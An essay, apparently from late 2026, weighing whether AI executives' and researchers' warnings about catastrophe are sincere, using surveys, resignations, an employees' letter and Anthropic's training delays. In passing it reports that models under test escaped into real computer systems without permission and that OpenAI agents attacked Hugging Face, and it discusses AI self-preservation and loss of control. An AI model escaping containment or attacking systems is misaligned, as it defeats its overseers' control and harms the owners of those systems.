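Altman's later warnings contradict his earlier reassurances less than they seem to. In December 2024 he also said that many of the safety concerns belonged to the long period between human-level AI and superintelligence. When he said that the next couple of generations wouldn't need heavy regulation, OpenAI's best models were versions of GPT-4. By autumn 2026 the company was selling GPT-6. His wording left him room to become worried later, though that may have been luck.

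### Amodei changes his mind about speed

In October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. His estimate covered wars over AI, people misusing it, and failures of the models. A year later he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on how good the future could be. Lovely thinks Amodei wrote it partly to respond to his reputation as a "doomer".

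In November 2024 an interviewer asked Amodei for his current estimate. He said that he had never liked the question, that developers should measure risks as they came up, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". In September 2026 he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

Amodei clearly changed his mind about speed, but his view of the danger may not have changed much. His essays and interviews became much more optimistic in 2024. Yet three months before the 2024 interview, he wrote to California's governor that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 he said at an Axios event that there was a 25 percent chance of things going really badly, the top of his range from 2023.

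### Pressure, evidence or audience?

Lovely argued in Obsolete in December 2024 that Altman and Amodei had softened because their growing companies had to please investors, lawyers and regulators. He thought the fear of regulation mattered most. The dates fit his explanation fairly well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, a month before Altman published his cheerful essay. Amazon agreed to put another $4 billion into Anthropic in the same month that Amodei said the last thing anyone wanted was to slow down.

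By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had grown much larger and were preparing to sell shares to the public, yet both chief executives were warning about the danger more loudly than they had in years. If the need to please investors were the whole explanation for their earlier quiet, they should have become quieter still. Critics who say this need made Amodei play down the danger in 2024 and play it up in 2026 would need to explain why what investors wanted to hear had reversed.

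They have a better version of the argument. In 2024 a warning might have helped pass a law that the labs could otherwise avoid. By 2026 several states had passed laws and Congress was angry, so a lab that expected regulation anyway had more to gain by helping write it. This accounts for both changes of tone, but it also suggests that the labs would ask for rules that burden them little, and Amodei's waiting period doesn't fit that.

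Both men may have been responding to what their models did. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models under test had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. In August, weeks before either man publicly called for a slowdown, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

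If new evidence changed executives' minds, it should have affected people with different interests at about the same time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had made chief scientist of its superintelligence lab a year earlier, wrote, "The problem statement is real." He added that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. The signatories share their employers' financial interests, but they spoke out two months before Amodei and Altman did, so they weren't just repeating their bosses.

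New evidence is a weaker explanation for the executives' optimism in 2023 and 2024. Lovely allows that they may have been reassured that ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, but he thinks it would be a grave mistake to conclude from this that anyone could control a superintelligence. He is right that this doesn't follow, but intelligent people do become less afraid of things that haven't hurt them yet.

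The executives were also speaking to different audiences. Altman could be blunter with investors who had come to hear about the future than with senators who could regulate his company. When Fox News asked him in December 2024 what would happen if AI decided to take over, he said that society was already good at working with things more capable than any one person, such as the internet and institutions.

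We can partly remove the effect of the audience by comparing two posts from Altman's personal blog. The February 2015 post was about extinction, which *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention. But his readership had also changed. Mainly startup founders would have read a post of his in 2015, while by 2024 one could make headlines around the world.

Public anger almost certainly affected when Altman spoke in September 2026. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and two days after that Altman's message to his staff became public. By then it was probably riskier for the head of an AI lab to say nothing about the danger than to admit it. Altman's argument for giving safety more attention was partly about reputation.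 He said it would have a downside but would help maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

Pressure and audience seem to explain most of the softening in 2023 and 2024, because neither man pointed to any discovery that had made superintelligence safer. New evidence better explains the warnings of 2026, since the models had escaped and employees became alarmed before their bosses spoke. But outrage probably determined the week Altman agreed.

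### What did people give up when they left?

Executives who stay in their jobs rarely lose their financial interest, so people who resign offer another way to apply the test. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, ten years after it bought his startup for $44 million. Alexander counts him among the experts with no ties to a major AI company, shortly after mentioning that he quit Google. It is more accurate to say that Hinton had a large interest in AI's success for a decade and warned about it anyway. He estimated the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent.

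Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. But he had changed his mind while Google was still paying him. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, until the latest language models convinced him that it was much closer. Losing his Google salary therefore doesn't explain why his view changed. He was 75 when he left, so he gave up less future income than a younger researcher would have, and he gained a much larger audience.

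Daniel Kokotajlo passes both parts of the test. He published a detailed forecast of AI's progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, and he was still warning about AI after he left in 2024. OpenAI asked him to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He refused, which Alexander writes could have cost him $2 million in equity. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but Kokotajlo couldn't have known that when he refused.

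Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit that warns about AI, so his funding and influence depend on people taking the danger seriously. This gives him a financial interest too, though a smaller one than shares in OpenAI would. Alexander isn't a neutral source here, because he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control.

Coxon gave up less than the first reports might suggest. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and employees' shares begin to vest after six (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He left with no Anthropic shares, so he gave up the ones he would have received by staying. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could profit if talk of doom makes AI companies more valuable, or lose money if it leads to strict laws.

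He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to happen because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His resignation is strong evidence that he was afraid, but he wasn't revealing misconduct he had witnessed.

### LeCun leaves Meta and stays calm

Yann LeCun is the best-known skeptic whose interests have changed. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he still says he isn't worried. If he had dismissed the danger only to please Zuckerberg, he could have stopped once he left, so his consistency is evidence that he is sincere, just as Kokotajlo's is.

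Unlike Hinton, though, LeCun left for another AI business. His new company is worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, and he could lose a fortune if governments restricted AI research. He still has a financial reason to be calm about AI risk, so we haven't seen what he would say with no financial interest.

One technical belief could also explain both LeCun's calm and his new company. He argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and don't understand the physical world. Someone who believes this has little reason to fear the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and good reason to start a company that builds something else. The company benefits if investors agree with him, but he was making this argument long before he started it.

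### Why the people who leave aren't typical

Reporters write about researchers who resign because they think AI might kill everyone, but not about those who leave for a competitor that pays more. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are very worried about catastrophe and 800 are not. If a tenth of each group leaves, 20 of those leaving are very worried and 80 are not. Suppose 10 of the 20 explain their worries in public, and one of the 80 writes a post saying that everything is fine. The public then hears from 11 people, 10 of whom are very worried, although four-fifths of those who left were not.

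Money also affects who leaves. A researcher already rich from her shares can more easily afford to resign on principle than one with a new mortgage. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign bias the sample in the other direction by silencing some of the people with the most to criticise.

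If the most worried employees keep resigning, those who remain will seem calmer on average even if nobody has changed their mind. At Anthropic, however, some of those who stayed publicly agreed with Coxon. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger's job depends on alignment remaining an important problem, but he was also telling the public that his employer hadn't solved it just as the company was preparing to sell its shares.

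## What do experts without a commercial stake think?

Few employees resign over safety, and those who do once chose to work at an AI company. Thousands of other AI researchers have never worked at a leading lab, so their opinions can help test whether commercial interests explain the warnings of catastrophe from frontier labs and the dismissals from companies such as Nvidia and Meta. Either view would look self-interested if only people at those companies held it.

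Alexander thinks this comparison settles the matter for the concerned leaders because, he says, experts with no ties to big companies are "just as concerned" as those who have them. There is good evidence that many independent experts are worried, but much weaker evidence that they are as worried as the labs' own staff.

### What conference authors say about extinction

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. According to Alexander, most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. He writes that over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and that 72 percent wanted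 safety research to have a higher priority.

The previous survey makes his first figure believable but a little hard to interpret. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put several versions of the extinction question to 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. The most general version asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

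Another version asked about the same outcome, but only if it was caused by people's inability to control AI. The median was 10 percent, higher than for the general version, which is inconsistent if taken literally because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different researchers answered each version, and the mention of losing control probably brought a vivid story to mind. If Alexander's "over half" comes from this version, little had changed by 2024, but if it comes from the general one, the median had at least doubled in a year.

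Critics have also attacked the survey for asking about extinction at all. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the question promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Grace defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and she is right that different versions of the question drew broadly similar answers. But every version asked for a probability of disaster, so the similarity doesn't answer this objection.

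A more serious problem is that only 15 percent of the researchers invited responded. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader suggested that researchers who weren't worried might not have opened the survey. Grace's team had tried to prevent this by offering $50 and saying little in advance about the questions.

Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, 150 respond, and 75 of those give at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. If the 850 who didn't respond are only half as likely to give that answer, about 213 of them would. The share among all 1,000 would then be 29 percent instead of 50. That is still far too many worried researchers for lab executives to have invented the fear.

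Self-selection can distort a survey much more than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how a Harvard audience answered a slightly altered version of the general question before hearing the speakers. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times what AI researchers had given in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI and extinction are not typical, though AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023.

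Surveys also define "catastrophe" differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina would have met that threshold. The result therefore isn't directly comparable with those of Grace's surveys, which sound far less alarming.

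### What worries researchers most?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a study from University College London, provides the best evidence that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. In the summer of 2024, 4,260 researchers answered an open question about the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, compared with 10.6 percent who named malicious use and 8.8 percent misinformation. Including everyone who mentioned alignment, control or human disempowerment brings the total to at most about 8 percent.

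The results conflict less than they seem to, because people can take a risk seriously without it being their main worry. Nearly all homeowners insure their house against fire, but most would say they worry more about the damp or the boiler. Still, extinction is so much worse than misinformation that someone who firmly believed in a 10 percent chance of it would probably mention it first. I suspect many researchers who write "10 percent" on a form rarely think about the number again.

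O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 7.6 percent, so their sample may be unrepresentative as well. They found that 5 percent of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable worried about extinction or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't think so. We would expect this if forecasts about AI's capabilities shape people's fears, regardless of who employs them.

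Both surveys took place two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so opinion may have shifted since. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, someone could favour that because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

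### A tool or an agent?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people. They were among 1,090 invited by email, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

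Among the experts, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. So at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Experts who knew more about safety research were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn a bad system off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

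Learning about AI safety may make experts more worried about catastrophic risks, but the evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that view. The correlation could also arise because worried people read more about safety. Field had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, and their opinions barely changed.

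Field's summary also understates what the experts knew. It gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that was the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had heard the term.

### Are people at AI companies more worried?

In Field's survey, people working in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 3.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But the percentages he reports imply that only about 14 respondents worked in industry, so the gap between them and the academics could easily be due to chance.

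O'Donovan and colleagues found something similar in a much larger sample. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. We would expect the opposite if working for a company generally made people exaggerate the danger.

But neither survey separates frontier labs from other companies, and a programmer at an insurance firm has no reason to share Anthropic's commercial interests. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) come closer in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

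Lab researchers may expect faster progress because they have seen unreleased models, because people who already expect it join labs, or because their shares will be worth more if it happens. Twenty-five interviews can't show which of these explanations is right, but they give reason to doubt Alexander's claim that independent experts are "just as concerned" as the labs' staff.

### Forecasters with good records

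Experts on AI might overestimate its dangers because they spend their lives thinking about it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, compared them with people who had no special connection to the field. It held a tournament with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political and economic events.

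The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the estimates were 12 percent and about 2 percent. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their estimates didn't converge.

These results suggest that commercial interests are not the only reason people doubt catastrophe. The superforecasters had no chips or open models to sell, and most of them thought extinction very unlikely. Even so, 0.38 percent is about one chance in 260, a risk of death that few people would accept when boarding a flight.

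The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI. After eight weeks, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Their estimates were closer, at roughly 40 and 30 percent, for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would transform the world.

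By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term predictions. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and people with better short-term records didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction. But both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent, and a system did so that July. This is a reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction, though a system can excel at mathematics without being dangerous.

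### Who signed the employees' letter?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 share their employers' interests, but their letter shows whether people other than executives are worried, including at companies whose leaders are skeptics.

A copy of the list from July 28 has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The companies differ enormously in size, so these totals make the evidence that people's views follow their employer's look stronger than it is. Google's parent company had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2025 and Meta about 79,000, so roughly one in 1,000 signed at Google and one in 1,300 at Meta. Those rates are almost the same, even though Google's leaders warn about losing control of AI and Zuckerberg mocks such talk. The comparison is rough because most of those employees don't build AI.

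Meta's signatories included its chief scientist; Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research; and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. Several others worked in safety or security, jobs that make people alert to danger, but the list also includes a data engineer and a content producer. On the day the chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

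Only 18 signatories came from anywhere else. At least ten worked at Microsoft, Amazon or the start-ups Thinking Machines and Inherent, so at most eight came from Nvidia, SpaceXAI and all other companies combined. This is weak evidence of opinion at Nvidia, because the letter was meant for employees of frontier AI developers and Nvidia's staff may never have seen it.

Signing was much less risky for employees at labs whose leaders approved. Amodei signed the letter himself, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

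The letter also asked for little. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the tools to slow down later if necessary. A far more demanding statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic who signed, five of Google DeepMind, four of OpenAI and none of Meta or xAI. Either lab employees became much more worried over the next nine months, or they preferred a request that wouldn't stop their work.

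### Nobody is entirely disinterested

Many university researchers need AI companies' money, even if they own no shares in them. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, in four leading computer science departments, most of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received some from large technology companies. Academics may also hope for a job at an AI company or need its computing power for experiments. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, most researchers thought the industry had too much influence over research priorities.

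It isn't obvious which way this biases them. A professor with a grant from Google has little reason to side with Amodei over Zuckerberg. But academics rely on open weights, because they can't study the inner workings of a model they can use only through a company's website, and most of the respondents wanted advanced models to be open source. Like Meta, they have an interest in keeping models open. If that interest biases them, it should make them underestimate the danger, so their worry is somewhat stronger evidence than it would otherwise be.

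Safety researchers have the opposite interest. Their field would shrink if everyone decided that AI was harmless, and many of their grants come from donors who fear catastrophe. Two of the most important donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were also early investors in Anthropic, so a non-profit that takes no money from AI labs may still depend on someone who has profited from a lab. However, most people probably enter the field because they are already worried, and those with the right skills could often earn more by building models.

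The people who run the surveys have interests too. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute have both received money from Moskovitz's philanthropy. The Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's survey trains safety researchers, and some of its participants were among his respondents. The forecasting institute still published low estimates from its superforecasters, so its funding evidently didn't determine its results.

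Critics of the extinction warnings can also benefit from their position. Some write books and newsletters for readers who enjoy seeing the industry's claims debunked, while others study bias or privacy and compete with safety researchers for grants and lawmakers' attention. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend more dialogue between researchers and the public, a subject their own department studies. These incentives don't make their data wrong, and writers who predict doom also have an incentive to please their readers.

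Experts further from the industry aren't neutral either. National security practitioners, for example, don't sell language models, but their careers involve anticipating threats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that a sizable minority of the practitioners it covers feared that humans would lose control of AI.

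These groups have different interests, and nearly all of them include both people who fear catastrophe and people who doubt it. This rules out the crudest accusation against either side of the industry, that it invented its view, because many academics share the lab executives' fear and the superforecasters share Nvidia and Meta's doubt.

The surveys can't show whether any particular executive is sincere. Suppose 100 people with the same range of opinions as the conference authors became heads of AI labs, and 45 of them thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If all 45 warned the public and 20 of the others did so for publicity, we would know that most of the 65 warnings were honest, but not whether Amodei's or Altman's was. The surveys also can't show whether Huang's confidence is sincere, because many people without a commercial stake are confident too.

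## Which actions are costly enough to show sincere belief?

The actions of executives such as Amodei and Huang can sometimes show whether they mean what they say, which surveys can't. Holding back a product worth a billion dollars is stronger evidence of sincerity than writing an essay about catastrophe, because anyone can write an essay in a weekend and few people would hold back such a product just for show.

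Expense alone is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies also spend billions on advertising. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an action reveals a hidden quality only if people who lack that quality wouldn't find the action worthwhile. In his example, employers can't see how able a job applicant is. They can infer it from a degree, even if the applicant learned nothing useful at university, as long as less able people find studying so hard that the higher salary a degree brings isn't worth it to them.

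An executive's action separates believers from pretenders only if a believer would gain from it and a pretender would lose. Suppose a delay costs a lab $500 million in sales, and the resulting reputation for caution is worth $200 million to any lab. A pretender who delayed would lose $300 million. A believer who also values the extra safety at $600 million would gain $300 million, so only the believer delays. But if investors reward the delay with another $400 million, a pretender would gain too, and delaying would no longer be evidence of sincere belief.

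### How much should one delay change our minds?

Real people are less predictable, so we have to work with probabilities. Suppose a believer would delay a model with probability 0.6 and a pretender with probability 0.3, and we start with even odds that the leader is a believer. If the leader delays, we multiply those odds by 0.6/0.3, using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds become two to one in favour of belief, so our estimate rises from 50 to 67 percent. If the leader does not delay, we multiply by 0.4/0.7 instead, and our estimate falls to 36 percent.

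Now suppose the delay also raises the company's share price. Pretenders now have a reason to delay, which they lacked before, and believers have an additional one. If the probability of delaying becomes 0.8 for believers and 0.7 for pretenders, the odds that the leader is sincere are only eight to seven, and our estimate rises to just 53 percent. This calculation depends on the reward the leader expected when he decided, so if the rise surprised him, the odds remain two to one.

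Three independent acts, each as strong evidence as the first delay, would raise the odds of sincere belief from even to eight to one. But steps that a company announces together are hardly independent, since whatever persuaded it to take one probably persuaded it to take the rest.

### Anthropic delays its next model

When Amodei published his legislative proposals on November 30, he also listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. It had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data) by at least six weeks, until January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment.

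*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on other "costly delays". Anthropic had postponed some launches until it could improve its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. It had also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the new model would bring in an extra $12 billion a year, the delay would hold back about $1.4 billion in sales. Anthropic would collect some of that later and lose some to rivals.

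However, part of the delay would also benefit a company that only pretended to believe in the risk. A lab's weights are among its most valuable property, so a company that cared only about money would want to secure them before training a better model. Computing power is also scarce, and Anthropic can use chips that aren't training a model to serve paying customers.

The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be a gain of $70 billion, about 50 times the sales delayed in the example. If Anthropic's managers expected that gain, we can infer almost nothing about their beliefs from the delay. But they could hardly have counted on it, because investors usually dislike delays. The encryption research may explain part of the rise, since Nolan reports that rumours of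 a breakthrough had circulated all weekend.

Anthropic also had reasons to make a gesture that week. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, 11 days before the essay. By the time of the essay, the company had raised its $81 billion, so bad news about the next model could no longer lower the offering price.

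But Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. The company did not say when this happened or which model was involved, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). If this was the delay that Amodei announced in November, Anthropic had risked telling investors about it before the sale, and the news can't explain much of the shares' later rise. If it was a different delay, Anthropic has accepted such a delay twice.

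### Fourteen days instead of ninety

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a new model made this research 20 percent faster, the lab would lose about three days of progress by waiting two weeks and 18 days by waiting 90. During the voluntary wait, staff can still use the model for safety and security work, which makes the sacrifice even smaller.

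A believer could reasonably try a short wait alone while asking for a long one that also binds his rivals. Someone pretending to believe might do the same, since three days of progress is little to give up for good publicity. Parekh notes that Amodei describes all the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them without breaking a promise.

The wait does restrict the work that Anthropic considers most valuable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that rivals would beat it if it failed at this. A company that wanted to look careful without giving up anything important could have limited other work.

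Of these steps, transferring staff may be the biggest sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and monitoring, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These people are very hard to replace. A company that was only pretending to worry about the risk could have announced a delay without moving its best researchers.

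Outsiders can't easily see what those employees do, and alignment work also makes Claude more reliable for paying customers. Anthropic has let evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture into the company, and they may be able to check. Without evaluators inside, a lab could call any slow project a safety measure.

### Holding back Mythos and refusing the Pentagon

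In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the company worked with partners to find and close security flaws. The danger was real, as the research group Epoch AI found in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear.

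Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting the release of Mythos, at least until June, when it launched a model of the same class for general use with extra safeguards. But a company with no fear of extinction might have done the same, because criminals could have used Mythos within days and their victims would have sued. The restriction also brought Anthropic publicity, much as withholding GPT-2 did for OpenAI. The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic thought Mythos was a dangerous hacking tool, but not that it believed AI might take over the world.

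The harm to Anthropic was clearer in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company later warned investors of "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide.

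A company that cared only about profit would probably have given in, though Anthropic may not have foreseen how harshly the government would respond. The refusal suggests that Anthropic's leaders are willing to lose a powerful customer over a principle. But the principle concerned what people might do with AI, so the refusal isn't direct evidence that the leaders fear losing control of it.

### Does selling shares count against Amodei?

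Taking an AI company public looks inconsistent with believing that AI may cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, and it was still preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, points out that investors will press the company to build better models than its competitors, which could increasingly conflict with its safety promises.

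But Amodei thinks that a careful company at the frontier can pull the others towards better practices, and that strategy requires a great deal of money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Amodei would sell shares whether or not he was sincere, so the sale is very weak evidence of his sincerity, although it is a good reason to ask whether the strategy makes sense.

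The company's structure is slightly better evidence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can choose a majority of the board and whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Founders often keep control for ordinary reasons, as Zuckerberg did at Meta, but they rarely let outsiders choose most of the directors. However, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree, so they gave up less than it seems.

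Anthropic also warned buyers that its directors must weigh the public benefit alongside shareholders' interests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This will make it harder for shareholders to complain if the directors sacrifice profit for safety, but it doesn't oblige Amodei to accept large costs.

### Meta's late agent

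If Anthropic deserves some credit for a six-week delay, so does Meta for holding back its Muse agent for several months. ABC News reported that Zuckerberg cited safety and security.

We can't tell how much of Meta's delay was voluntary. In July Zuckerberg told staff that work on agents was going more slowly than he expected, and a company with a late product has reason to attribute the delay to caution. Anthropic's delay is open to the same suspicion, but Amodei announced it with a date, so people can check in January whether training has begun. Zuckerberg described Meta's delay only after it was over.

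Even if safety was the only reason for Meta's delay, the delay would not show a belief in extinction risk. A company that thought extinction impossible would still want to fix an unsafe agent before releasing it, as Zuckerberg's argument about ordinary incentives implies. The delay is modest evidence that he believes that argument.

### "If you believe it, stop"

In September critics proposed a much harsher test, which was whether the labs would hold back on their own. Sacks thought they should slow down by themselves if they had to, and told a reporter that "this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Huang made the argument at more length on Ezra Klein's podcast. He said that AI labs are "companies with agency" and that nobody is forcing them to launch a product they think is unsafe, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang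 says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026).

Huang is right about individual products. A lab can always hold one back, as Anthropic did when it postponed launches to improve its classifiers. But to infer from Amodei's continued work on AI that he is insincere, one must also assume that he would stop if he really thought building it might end in catastrophe.

That step fails if someone can believe in the danger and still have a reason to go on. Smokers, for example, know that cigarettes kill but keep smoking. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone who must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is the dangerous one. Cancelling the project would wreck their career. Unless they value humanity's future more than 100 times as much as that career,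 they will go ahead, perhaps selfishly, while sincerely believing in the risk.

Competition makes stopping even less attractive. Suppose there are two labs, and a believer counts a catastrophe as equal to losing 100 units of business, while a pretender gives it no weight.

| What the labs do | Business gain to this lab | Chance of catastrophe | Total value to a believer | Total value to a pretender |
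|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 10 | 20% | −10 | 10 |
| Only this lab stops | 0 | 18% | −18 | 0 |
| Only the rival stops | 15 | 18% | −3 | 15 |
| Both slow down | 8 | 10% | −2 | 8 |

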